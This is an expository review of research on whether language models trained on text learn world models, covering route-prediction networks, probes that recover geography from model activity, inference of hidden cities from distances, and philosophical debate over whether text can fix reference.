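Much of the improvement over the original experiment came without the new tasks. Teoh and colleagues trained on six passes through the data instead of one, and their ordinary next-token network scored 65% and 85%, compared with 50% and 74% for Vafa's. The two studies may differ in other ways, but the original network probably needed more training.

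Networks trained on shortest routes were much harder to improve. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained networks for thirty passes through the shortest-route data. With ordinary training, the network recognized the same place 10.8% of the time, about as often as in the original experiment. Training it to predict eight tokens at once raised this to 11.4%, and also tying the predictions to its later internal states raised it to 14.3%. Both modified networks were slightly worse at telling places apart than the ordinary one.

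Learning to predict further ahead can also make a model give extra weight to steps that never occur. Zhong and colleagues demonstrate this with two paths that meet, A to C to E and B to D to E. A model that learns one step at a time learns only the steps it sees. Because C and D both lead to E, learning to predict two steps ahead as well makes the model give extra weight to going from A to D, which never happens. On a simulated street network, predicting four tokens at once raised the probability of a typical illegal shortcut about sixfold, though only to roughly one in 7,500.

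Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, tested whether networks learn facts that follow from the training data but never appear in it. For example, if moving left from place 2 leads to place 1, and right always undoes left, then moving right from place 1 must lead to place 2. They built artificial worlds with 1,024 places and withheld 5% of the moves, all of which were implied by the rest. Networks that saw every intermediate place learned the training moves but did no better than chance on the withheld ones.

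Detkov and Thomson hid the intermediate places, so that a network had to work out where two moves in a row would lead. Accuracy on the missing moves rose to an average of 96% for three kinds of rule, but did not rise for rules under which repeating one move several times returns to the start. Accuracy also depended on the number of inferences required. A transformer trained on pairs of moves correctly inferred 95% of the facts that follow directly from the data, but only 49% of those that required inferring another missing fact first.

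A similar change helped language models. Detkov and Thomson retrained small models on sentences about people from a family database, with the names changed. The models rarely learned who someone's grandparent was from sentences like "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera". Accuracy rose to 73% with sentences like "Dana's parent's parent is Vera", which leave out the person in between. Both versions describe the same family, so the phrasing of a fact can affect what a model infers from it.

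### More data or different data

Scale alone does not remove these failures. The taxi network trained on routes with altered street lengths was about seventeen times as large as the one trained on plain shortest routes and had about fourteen times as much training text, yet their scores were similar. The network trained on random routes did far better than the altered-length network, though it was no larger. It had almost three times as much text, but the variety of its routes probably mattered more. In the artificial worlds, Detkov and Thomson enlarged the network, the world and the amount of computation, and ordinary training still didn't recover the missing moves.

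Scale helps more with mistakes about situations that the text does cover. *From Word to World* (2025) trained language models to predict what happens next in text-based environments, such as a simulated web shop. Their accuracy rose with more data and larger models, and in the most varied environment it was still rising at 160,000 examples. But this accuracy was for predictions one step ahead, and the taxi networks were also almost perfect at predicting one step ahead.

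Vafa and colleagues measured both accuracy and consistency on puzzles about where three people sit. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a 2024 model from Meta, correctly answered 85% of fully specified puzzles, and the 70-billion-parameter version answered 98%. The share of cases in which the model treated two equivalent sets of clues alike rose only from 18% to 25%.

### The distance between optimal and nearly optimal

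The theorem about street maps holds at zero error, and a small error does not guarantee a nearly correct map. Suppose a predictor's average excess loss is ε bits per token, and some kind of situation makes up a share f of the training text. The average excess in that situation can then be as high as

ε / f

When a junction has only one real exit, guessing evenly between that street and an imaginary one adds one bit to the loss for that turn. The average loss alone can rule out such guessing at a particular junction only if the excess loss, ε, is smaller than the share of all taxi turns made there. An average Manhattan junction has 1/4,580 of the turns, so ε must be below about 0.0002 bits per turn. For a junction on a quiet side street, ε must be much smaller.

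A model's excess loss would have to be far too small to measure before it could show that the model had learned a rare fact in ordinary text, such as the candle's burning rate. A very low loss is therefore good evidence that a model has learned the common regularities, but it doesn't establish that the model has learned any particular rare one.

If f is zero, even an optimal predictor may get the situation wrong. Shortest routes never contain a random detour, so a network can keep getting better at predicting them without learning to recover from one. Learning to predict random routes, which include such turns, can also make a network better at handling detours, as the longer training by Teoh's group suggests.

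## Cities on a map: geography recovered from text

Lists of Othello moves and taxi routes record very little besides the system that produced them, but ordinary writing mixes geography with many other subjects, and most sentences that mention Nashville don't give its location. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether models trained on such writing encode where places are.

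The researchers studied two families of text-only models, Meta's Llama-2 (7 to 70 billion parameters) and the smaller open Pythia models. Their largest dataset has 39,585 places around the world, including cities, lakes and buildings. Two others cover the United States and New York City, and three more contain dates. They ran each name through a model, recorded the activity at its last token, and fitted a linear probe to predict the coordinates or date. They tested the probe on names not used to fit it.

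| What the probe predicts | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters (R²) | Llama-2, 70 billion parameters (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| places worldwide | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| places in the United States | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| places in New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| years in which historical figures died | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| release dates of songs, films and books | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| dates of newspaper headlines | 0.56 | 0.75 |

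A more flexible probe did barely better, reaching 0.93 for places worldwide in the largest model. Scores were lowest for New York, as Gurnee and Tegmark had expected, because few people write about places such as the Borden Avenue Bridge. Pythia scored lower than Llama-2, probably because it was trained on 300 billion tokens instead of two trillion.

Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that a probe could produce a map the model doesn't have. If a model only encodes which country each place is in, the probe can learn a location for each country and put every town at its country's center. To test for this, they refitted the probe, leaving out one country each time. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Random guesses would score 0.5. For the largest model, this error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when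 the place's country was left out. The probe usually put the missing country in roughly the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has its own map.

### A rough map without a neural network

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, made a crude map of the United States by counting words. In samples of three to five million words from three newspapers, they compared the contexts in which the names of 50 large cities appeared. They then arranged the cities on a flat sheet so that those with similar contexts were close together. The cities' positions correlated with true longitude at 0.29 to 0.61, depending on the newspaper, and with latitude at 0.32 to 0.44.

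The pattern might arise because newspaper stories often open with the name of a city and its state. Louwerse and Zwaan checked this with a trillion-word collection of web text, counting only how often two city names appeared within five words of each other. The correlations were 0.36 for longitude and 0.32 for latitude. When 28 students from Memphis marked the same cities on a blank sheet, the average positions they marked correlated with the true ones at above 0.8. However, the number of times a city's name appeared in the newspapers was a better guide to its population than the students' estimates.

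Gatti et al. (2022) point out in *Spatial representations without spatial computations* that the method can't distinguish the real map from one with north and south reversed. The probes in the later work avoid this problem because they learn which way is north from thousands of true coordinates.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, applied the older idea to the places Gurnee and Tegmark used. He used static word vectors, which represent each word as a fixed list of 300 numbers summarizing which words appear near it. He averaged the vectors of the words in each place name and fitted the same kind of linear probe. He also tried vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which are separate even for places that share a name.

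| What the probe reads | R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error (km) |
|---|---|---|
| average of word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 |
| vector of the Wikipedia article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 |

The article vectors have an advantage, because a language model must work out which place is meant from the name alone. Even so, fixed associations between words account for much of the accuracy that Gurnee and Tegmark reported. Barenholtz found that the names of eastern places have vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the names of western places are closer to American universities, so a probe for longitude partly picks up association with British spelling. The names of southern places have vectors closer to words such as "dengue".

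### Countries or coordinates?

Most of the score comes from identifying the right country. Barenholtz calculated that knowing each place's country and always guessing that country's average coordinates gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Within countries, the positions decoded from Llama-2 correlated with the true ones at only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. Positions decoded from averaged word vectors were far worse, with correlations of about 0.05.

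Llama-2 encodes a fair amount about where places are inside their countries, as well as which countries they are in. Barenholtz's worldwide probe mostly missed this because he had fitted it to the whole world, where differences between countries outweigh everything else. When he removed from the model's activity everything that a place's country could predict, and fitted a new probe to the rest, the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53.

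When Barenholtz also left out whole continents, every model and every set of vectors did worse than guessing the average location. For latitude, this is good evidence against a single worldwide scale that a linear probe can extend to new continents. The test is less fair for longitude, because a linear probe would fail it even with a perfect globe. Suppose a model stored each city's exact position on a globe as three coordinates, and a linear probe learned longitude from cities spread evenly between 0° and 140° east at one latitude. The best probe would put Memphis, at 90° west, at about 47° east, an error of 137°. When Barenholtz left out the Americas, the median error in longitude for Llama-2 was 152°.

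### Why nearby places share words

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how counting words can yield a map. They assume that two places appear together more or less often than chance by a factor that depends only on the distance between them:

P(i and j together) = P(i) × P(j) × C(distance from i to j)

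They prove that word vectors learned from such counts vary in waves across the map. The strongest components change gradually, for instance from one coast to the other, and weaker ones add finer detail. A linear probe can recover coordinates by adding a few of these waves. The predicted waves for the 48 contiguous US states roughly matched those Karkada and colleagues found in word vectors and language models.

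Karkada and colleagues argue that text can reveal where places are even if their names never appear together, although they tested this kind of deletion only on months. They took word co-occurrence counts from Wikipedia and deleted every co-occurrence between two month names. The resulting vectors still arranged the months in a circle in the right order, because words such as "ski" and "beach" appear more often near some months than others. A single hidden variable, the time of year, affects so many words that deleting the co-occurrences between months makes little difference.

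Gurnee and Tegmark presented their result as evidence for a model of the real world rather than "an enormous collection of superficial statistics". The later work on word vectors weakens that contrast. The statistics themselves reflect geography, because people travel to, trade with and write about places near them. A place name by itself contains almost no information about location, so whatever a probe recovers from the vectors must have come from the training text. In Othello, by contrast, the board can be computed from the list of moves. The word-vector results therefore strengthen the claim that ordinary text contains a map, though they weaken the claim that a deep network has to compute one.

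To lower its loss on text about Nashville, a model must learn how the name changes the odds of words like "Memphis", "Tennessee" and "humid". Those odds depend partly on where Nashville is, but a model can get them right without storing the city's latitude.

### Tests of whether models use location

Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for single neurons that respond to location and altered their activity. When they fixed one such neuron at zero in the smallest Llama-2 model, the predictions that worsened most were mostly codes for tropical climates. When they did the same to another, the worst-affected predictions were often the word "Europe", as in a sentence that calls Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. A third neuron tracks time, and setting it to different values changed the decade that the model predicted for a famous song, film and book. These neurons affect the output,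 but the tropics and Europe are broad regions, like the countries that account for most of the probes' accuracy.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a more direct test, in which researchers shifted a model's activity for a city's name along the directions their probes had found for latitude and longitude. Shifting it away from the true location made the model much worse at naming the city's country. Shifting it toward the true location helped only slightly. The drop in accuracy suggests that the model uses these directions, though pushing a network's activity far from its usual range can also cause errors for other reasons.

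A model's use of spatial information is easier to demonstrate when the prompt describes a spatial situation. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) replaced a model's activity partway through a spatial task with activity from a different situation, and the answers shifted toward the second situation. Removing the most important spatial features cut accuracy by 29% on questions about orientation, while removing unrelated features had almost no effect. A comparable test for cities would move a city's encoded position a few hundred kilometers and check whether the model's answers about its neighbors, climate and distances all change to match.

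### The city with no name

Experiments on real places are weakened by the fact that some of the training text states the answer. Wikipedia gives the coordinates of many towns, and public databases list millions more. The August 2025 blog post *how does a blind model see the earth* illustrates the problem. Its author gave many models one pair of coordinates at a time and asked for "Land" or "Water" (as quoted in Willison, 2025). The smallest model put land everywhere, medium-sized ones produced smooth blobs where the continents should be, and the largest text-only Llama 3.1 produced recognizable coastlines. The author argues that a model relying on memorized towns would have produced spikes around cities instead of blobs. Commenters replied that the models had probably been trained on tables of coordinates, and that filling in the gaps between entries could also produce smooth blobs.

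Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, removed this weakness by replacing the names of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos with codes such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5, continuing its training on a small new set of documents. Each document gave the distance or compass direction between a coded city and another place. A typical one gave the distance from Santiago to City 50337 as 11,800 kilometers.

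The researchers used 500 known cities for each code, all at least 2,000 kilometers from the coded city, so that the model couldn't pick up the name of a neighbor. They added a random error of up to 200 kilometers to each distance and rounded the result to the nearest hundred, which kept the model from matching it to a memorized figure. No document named the coded city or its country. However, a standing instruction stated that the codes stood for real cities, so the model didn't have to infer this.

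Three distances are enough to locate a city. Suppose one document puts it 5,800 kilometers from New York and another puts it 6,500 kilometers from Nairobi. Each distance defines a circle on which the city must lie, and the two circles cross at only two points, one at Paris and the other in the Atlantic off Mauritania. Santiago is about 11,600 kilometers from the first point and 7,800 from the second. A third document gives the city's distance from Santiago with an error of about 200 kilometers, which is still accurate enough to show that the city is Paris.

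The same reasoning works as algebra. Let x be the position of the unknown city on a globe of radius 1, and let a, b and c be the positions of the three known ones. If R is the earth's radius and the three distances are d₁, d₂ and d₃, then

a · x = cos(d₁/R), b · x = cos(d₂/R), c · x = cos(d₃/R)

These are three linear equations in the three coordinates of x. They have a single solution unless the known cities all lie on one great circle, such as the equator.

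### What the fine-tuned model could answer

After fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 predicted distances to new faraway cities with an average error of 283 kilometers. Treutlein and colleagues then asked it questions unlike anything in the fine-tuning documents, which it had to answer without writing out any reasoning. When asked which city a code stood for, it gave the right name 56% of the time. A model that knew the five names but guessed which code matched each would score 20%. It also gave an average probability of 57% to the right local food when the four wrong options came from nearby countries. For Paris, it had to pick boeuf bourguignon over dishes such as beef Wellington. GPT-4 did much better on such questions, and its average error on distances was about 180 kilometers.

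GPT-3.5 had already learned where Paris is and what people eat there. Training on the distances added the fact that City 50337 is Paris, and the model could then apply everything else it had learned about Paris. The taxi and orbit networks mostly failed at this kind of transfer. GPT-3.5 may have succeeded partly because its earlier training had already connected the location of Paris to thousands of other facts.

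Putting the same documents in the prompt worked far less well than fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 did no better than the baseline with up to 200 documents, and going from 10 to 200 hardly helped. GPT-4o did better but still fell short of fine-tuning. The comparison is uneven because the fine-tuned model had trained on about 5,000 documents for each city, and neither model could do the geometry step by step. Still, the weak results from prompting make it likely that the fine-tuned model worked out the city during training, rather than recalling distances and solving for the location for each question.

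The method also failed for some cities. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even after the researchers added distances to nearby Turkish cities. The model could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French town. Treutlein and colleagues attributed these errors to a bias toward famous cities that the model acquired in earlier training, and they chose their five cities to avoid it.

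The documents contained enough information to avoid such mistakes, so the failure was one of learning. Ankara and Istanbul are about 350 kilometers apart, and confusing them changes the distance to a faraway city by about 220 kilometers on average. An ideal reader would notice such a consistent difference after a few documents. But this difference is smaller than GPT-3.5's average error of 283 kilometers, so correcting the city would have removed only part of the model's loss.

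### New cities in the Atlantic

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested the same kind of inference on small transformers trained without ordinary text. The training data identified 5,075 real cities only by code numbers and gave the answers to seven kinds of geometric question, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The data included no coordinates, but linear probes could recover them from models trained on most of the tasks. In a model trained on all seven, a world map was visible without a probe in the two strongest components of the model's activity.

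Park then invented 100 cities on an Atlantic island called Atlantis and fine-tuned the seven-task model on questions about them. The model could use the new cities in the other tasks if it had learned them through angles, but only for distances if it had learned them through distances, even though distances fix their locations just as well. GPT-3.5, by contrast, could answer questions about food after training mainly on distances. Perhaps it was easier to link a code to a city the model already knew than to add a new place to its map. Either way, documents can determine a fact without training storing it in a usable form.

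### How many written facts are enough?

A predictor can recover an unstated fact if enough written facts depend on it. It needs fewer of them when each would change more if the unstated fact were different. Suppose a reader must choose between two locations for City 50337, using distances that include the errors Treutlein and colleagues added. To be right about 90% of the time, the reader needs roughly 2 distances if the locations are 350 kilometers apart, 19 if they are 100 kilometers apart, and 1,900 if they are 10 kilometers apart. Distances to the 500 known cities in the experiment would be enough to separate locations about 20 kilometers apart.

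Treutlein and colleagues tested the same principle on coins. Each document reported a single toss, and the hidden fact was whether the coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. Even an ideal reader needs at least 122 tosses to be 90% sure which. GPT-3.5 didn't reliably give the right figure, but models trained on the 80% coin usually assigned a higher probability to the answer "80%" than models trained on the 70% coin did. This difference alone let the researchers identify the coin in 22 of 24 training runs.

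Nashville's location affects what people write about roads, weather, football and neighboring towns, so deleting any one sentence about the city would do little to make its location harder to recover. Facts that affect little of what people write are much harder to recover. The address system what3words labels each small square of the earth's surface with three arbitrary words, so the labels of two squares give no information about the label of the square between them. When a commenter on the land-and-water post asked GPT-5 about a what3words address in Westminster, in central London, it answered that the place was probably at sea, even with web search turned on.

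## The octopus on the telegraph cable: whether text can fix what it is about

GPT-3.5 identified City 50337 by linking an unfamiliar code to a name it had already learned, "Paris". But "Paris" is also a string of letters, learned from other strings of letters. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that no amount of text can supply the link between words and things. A text-only model receives only *form*, their term for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page. They define *meaning* as the relation between a form and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, and that intent concerns something outside language.

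In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at statistics. After listening for a long time, it can predict B's replies accurately. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

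O manages small talk, because messages about daily life on the island mostly just need to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions for building one and asks what B thinks. O doesn't know what "coconut" and "rope" refer to, but it finds that B used to answer similarly worded messages about mangoes and nails with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A may well be satisfied, but Bender and Koller argue that she is supplying all the meaning herself. Later, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. O can't help, and A would discover the deception if she survived. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, generated "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

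### Reference and prediction

The story contains two claims that are easy to confuse. The reference claim is that O could not pick a coconut out of a row of objects, however well it used the word. The prediction claim is that O will sooner or later send a reply that B would never have sent. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) criticizes later papers for citing Bender and Koller as if they had measured how well particular models perform, when their central claim is about what form can teach in principle. But Bender and Koller also make the prediction claim, since they expect O to fail a sufficiently sensitive test of conversation.

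Only the prediction claim conflicts with Sutskever's argument. O could have a detailed model of how a catapult works, good enough to anticipate B's advice, and still not know which objects the model describes. Both sides think useful advice about the bear requires some kind of knowledge about sticks and bears, but they disagree about whether a predictor can get it from text.

Bender and Koller doubt that O could always reply convincingly, because people keep saying new things and O would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. Sutskever agrees that memorizing them all is impossible, but concludes that a good predictor must therefore model whatever produces the replies. Othello-GPT shows that a network trained on sequences can do more than memorize, since it predicted the right moves on edited boards that no legal game can reach.

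A simpler explanation for O's trouble with the bear is that it has heard only two people's small talk. If they never mentioned weapons or wild animals, the cable carried almost no information about either, and by the data-processing inequality no listener could have extracted more. Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, agree that this octopus would fail, but they ask about one that had also spent twenty years tapping the transatlantic internet cable. That octopus would have read a great deal about bears and might suggest something sensible. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that language models at the time often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult.

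The prediction claim therefore depends on what the text covers, and it has held up poorly for models trained on much of the web. An optimal predictor of B's messages could not fail the test, even when A asked about a bear. O is not an optimal predictor because its sample of messages was too narrow.

### Coconuts that might be stones

The reference claim is much harder to refute. Suppose O overhears islanders using the words "dap" and "fen". In one possible world, "dap" means coconut and "fen" means stone. In another, those meanings are swapped, and two other words also have different meanings.

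| What O hears | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Daps zorp. | Coconuts float. | Stones sink. |
| Fens don't zorp. | Stones don't float. | Coconuts don't sink. |
| A dap is blicker than a fen. | A coconut is lighter than a stone. | A stone is heavier than a coconut. |

All three sentences are true in both worlds. If the islanders also use each sentence equally often in both, then every text has the same probability in World 1 as in World 2, and Bayes' rule gives

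P(World 1 | text) / P(World 2 | text) = P(World 1) / P(World 2)

An octopus that starts out undecided will stay undecided. This doesn't make its predictions any worse, just as ignoring the unrecorded wind didn't hurt the weather diary reader's predictions. But if somebody shows it a coconut and a stone and asks for the dap, it has to guess.

O can still learn the structure, which is that there are two kinds of thing and the kind that zorps is also the blicker one. If O then saw a single coconut labeled "dap", it could work out the other three words from what it knew about floating and weight, so the text in this example leaves out just one bit of information.

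More text would help up to a point. Suppose the islanders also write about drinking the milk of a dap. Stones have no milk, so World 2 survives only if "drink" and "milk" change their meanings too. The more the islanders write, the harder it is to find a second reading that uses only familiar properties. There is always a contrived one, though. Exchange the things in the world in any way you like, and write π(a) for whatever takes the place of a. Then reinterpret each relation word R as a new relation R′ by the rule

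R′(π(a), π(b)) is true exactly when R(a, b) is true

A contrived reading of a text can preserve the truth value of every sentence. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite philosophical work going back to 1928 for the conclusion that structure-preserving mappings are too easy to find to establish reference by themselves. Most readers would reject the contrived reading at once, but they would be relying on a preference for natural meanings that doesn't come from the text.

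Othello-GPT is in the same position as O, because its lists of moves would have been identical if the players had used pebbles in a courtyard instead of discs on a board. An optimal predictor may need a world model that captures how things are related and how they change, but the need to predict can't determine whether that model is about coconuts or stones.

### What a learner can get from assertions

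Bender and Koller also imagine a model that has read all the Java code on GitHub but has never seen a program run. They argue that it would have no way to learn what the programs do. One objection is that programmers write tests into their code, such as a line asserting that x equals 3 just after a line that sets x to 3. Bender and Koller accept that these tests carry some information about meaning, but say that a learner would already need to be able to interpret them.

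In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) analyzed how much meaning a learner could acquire from assertions. Their learner can query any number of times whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, and it always gets the right answer. Real code gives a learner less information, because it contains only the assertions that programmers happened to write. The learner succeeds if it can represent expressions so that a fixed procedure can tell, in any context, which of them are equal.

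A learner that can check whether two expressions are equal can emulate their meaning if every expression has the same value wherever it appears, as in simple arithmetic. To represent "2+6", the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, checks whether each one equals "2+6", and stops at the first match, which is "8". It reaches the same string for "4+4", so it represents the two expressions as equal. It can therefore emulate addition without anything to connect "8" to eight coconuts.

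The method can fail when an expression's value depends on its context, as with variables in a program or pronouns in English. Merrill and colleagues prove this with programs that check whether a number n is less than a hidden constant M. Suppose the learner has asked about every n up to 1,000 and the check was true each time. M might be 1,001, which would make the check false for the next number, or infinite, which would make it true for every number. For any finite list of questions, some finite M would give the same answers as an infinite one.

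This theorem is about emulation without any mistakes in unlimited contexts. If n is at most a million, the learner can find out all it needs about M with about twenty questions, by halving the range each time. A next-token predictor that had seen programs only up to 1,000 would lose bits only on larger numbers, which might rarely come up. The researchers expect natural language to be harder than their artificial one but don't prove it. They also accept the reference claim outright if meaning consists of identifying objects in the world.

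### Entailment from an ideal language model

One sentence entails another if the second is true whenever the first is. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, prove that if speakers choose what to say in certain ways, an optimal predictor's probabilities can be used to determine which sentences entail which.

In the simplest version, speakers pick at random among the sentences they believe, and stopping is always one of the options. Suppose a speaker is equally likely to have no cats, one cat or two.

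| Cats | What the speaker might say next | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "I have no cats", or stop | 1/2 |
| 1 | "I have a cat", or stop | 1/2 |
| 2 | "I have a cat", "I have two cats", or stop | 1/3 |

Only a speaker with two cats can say "I have two cats". The probability of that sentence followed by "I have a cat" is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/27. The probability of saying "I have two cats" twice is also 1/27. The match shows that having two cats entails having a cat. In the other direction, the probability of "I have a cat" followed by "I have two cats" is again 1/27, or 0.037, but the probability of saying "I have a cat" twice is 0.120, because speakers with one cat can do that too. So having a cat doesn't entail having two. The general rule is that x entails y exactly when

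p(x, then y) = p(x, then x)

Real people don't choose true sentences at random. In the more realistic version, speakers follow principles that the philosopher Paul Grice described, balancing how much a sentence tells the listener against the effort of saying it. The listener absorbs everything the first time, so repetition has no value. The rule then becomes

p(x, then y) / p(x, then stop) = p(y, then y) / p(y, then stop)

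which means, roughly, that y is as redundant after x as it is after y itself. The speakers need only believe what they say, so the result concerns what sentences mean to them and doesn't require the sentences to be true.

These probabilities are hard to learn. Merrill and colleagues estimate that testing entailment between four-word sentences by counting would require a corpus of about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data. Ten-word sentences would require about 10¹⁷. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but the rule depends on the probability that someone says the same thing twice in a row. Such repetition is so rare that a model could get its probability badly wrong with almost no effect on its average loss.

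Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on actual models, including GPT-2 and Llama-2. It detected entailment well above chance on several standard collections of sentence pairs, and models with lower loss did better. But the test worked in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts. The theory says that speakers avoid sentences they have already implied, but on these collections the models gave entailed sentences *higher* probabilities.

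The likely reason is that people repeat themselves, for instance when they explain something. The researchers found that the preceding five sentences entailed the next one 0.24% of the time in Wikipedia and 1.88% of the time in a collection of news stories. If speakers always avoided redundancy, this would happen at most a few times in 100,000. The models had evidently learned something about entailment, but someone relying on the theory alone would have misread it. The researchers discovered the reversal because people had already labeled the sentence pairs.

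The 2022 paper also proves, more generally, that an ideal model's probabilities determine *any* relation of meaning, as long as any two candidate meanings differ in the probability they give to at least one text. Daps and fens don't meet this condition, because every text is equally probable in both worlds. The entailments are also the same in both, so O could learn all of them and still not know which things are coconuts.

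### Does meaning need a referent?

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that O can grasp meaning even if it can't find a coconut. People understand "aphid-sized accordion" though no such thing exists. They would also recognize a postage stamp made of clear glass, or one larger than a house, because a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter to have it delivered. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that a word's meaning comes mainly from its role among other concepts, in this case payment, letters and delivery. On this view, O knows much of what "coconut" means but lacks some parts, such as what a coconut looks like.

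*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) takes a similar position, using the philosopher Gottlob Frege's distinction between an expression's reference and its sense. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but have different senses. The paper argues that a model without reference could still carry something like sense.

Piantadosi and Hill think text can reveal conceptual roles because human concepts produced the text, just as the moon's movements can reveal gravity because gravity produced them. The orbit experiments weaken this comparison, because learning to predict positions did not carry over to forces. Their argument is also mainly about concepts in people's heads. It makes it more plausible that a language model learns how people think about coconuts, but it supports learning about coconuts themselves only to the extent that people think about them correctly.

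Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, take reference more seriously but argue that it is surprisingly easy to achieve. They imagine a logic student, Luke, who has read a single sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano, even though his only substantive belief about Peano is true of Gödel. If ants traced the same letters in the sand, the letters would not refer to anyone, because they would lack the history that connects Luke's use of the name, through other speakers, to Peano. The text that language models learn from has such a history too.

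They also use an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Twin Earth looks exactly like Earth, but its lakes and rivers contain a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knows chemistry, people on the two planets say the same things about "water", yet each group's word refers to the liquid on its own planet. This is the dap problem with human speakers instead of an octopus. By the same reasoning, O's "dap" might refer to coconuts simply because O picked it up from people who used it for coconuts.

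Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have settled the matter, because it is unclear whether a language model belongs to a community of speakers in the way Luke does. They also leave open whether the model itself, as opposed to its words, refers to anything. But if they are right, reference has little to do with prediction, because the history of "dap" would differ between the two worlds while every text, every prediction and everything inside O stayed the same.

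Coelho Mollo and Millière think more is needed. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding:

- connecting a representation to something in the world
- connecting it to sights, sounds and movements
- connecting it to other words
- reaching a shared understanding with a conversation partner
- connecting it to a store of knowledge

Only the connection to the world amounts to reference, since the other connections link representations to more representations. Adding images doesn't automatically provide that connection. In one thought experiment, brain implants record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network learns to continue the recordings. The network would have far richer data than a language model, but it would still be predicting recordings without touching anything itself.

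For Coelho Mollo and Millière, reference requires a causal link to the thing and a history of learning that gives the representation the function of representing that thing correctly. Text can provide the causal link secondhand. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because others have. Learning to predict the next token provides only the function of matching words, so they look to later training, in which human raters reward truthful answers. A model that had only learned to predict text would be a weaker candidate for reference, although they allow that a prompt could temporarily give its representations the function of representing the world correctly. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that only the connection to the world matters here but considers the problem unsolved.

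Sahlgren and Carlsson object to treating understanding as one thing that a system either has or lacks. Writing sensibly about doors, pointing to one, and opening one when a person carrying a heavy box calls out "door!" are different abilities. They think text is enough for the kind of understanding needed to use language coherently. But they accept that a text-only model could not recognize an actual bear, and so concede most of the reference claim.

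### An octopus with a camera

In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) give the octopus a camera. The octopus turns its photographs and the islanders' words into vectors, then looks for a transformation that aligns the two sets. Once it has matched enough words to pictures, it can apply the transformation to "coconut" and produce an image of something it has never seen.

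Suppose the islanders have a third word, "pell". "Dap" and "pell" often appear together, "dap" and "fen" less often, and "pell" and "fen" rarely. In the photographs, coconuts are often near driftwood, less often near stones, and driftwood is rarely near stones. There are six ways to match the three words to the three things, but only one ranks the pairs of words and the pairs of things in the same order of frequency. It matches "dap" to coconut, "pell" to driftwood and "fen" to stone, and the octopus can find it without anyone pointing at anything. If all three pairs were equally common, all six matchings would fit and the octopus would again be unable to choose between them.

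Ramidi and Scharp review experiments that do this with real data. In the first two rows of this table, a program had to match two new words to two new pictures, using the words it already knew as reference points. The other two rows come from a study that used no matched pairs.

| Task | Matched pairs given | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| two words, two pictures | about 21 | about 80% | 50% |
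| two words, two pictures | 83 | about 90% | 50% |
| ten categories, checking every possible matching | none | up to 100% | 10% |
| sorting photographs into ten categories (CIFAR-10) | none | 51.1% | 10% |

The results without matched pairs challenge another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments. They imagined a model with a large body of English text and a large collection of photographs, but no information about which words go with which pictures. They argued that it could not answer questions such as how many dogs in a photograph are jumping. Sorting pictures into ten categories is far easier than answering such questions, but 51.1% is well above the 10% expected if the text and photographs contained no information about how to match them.

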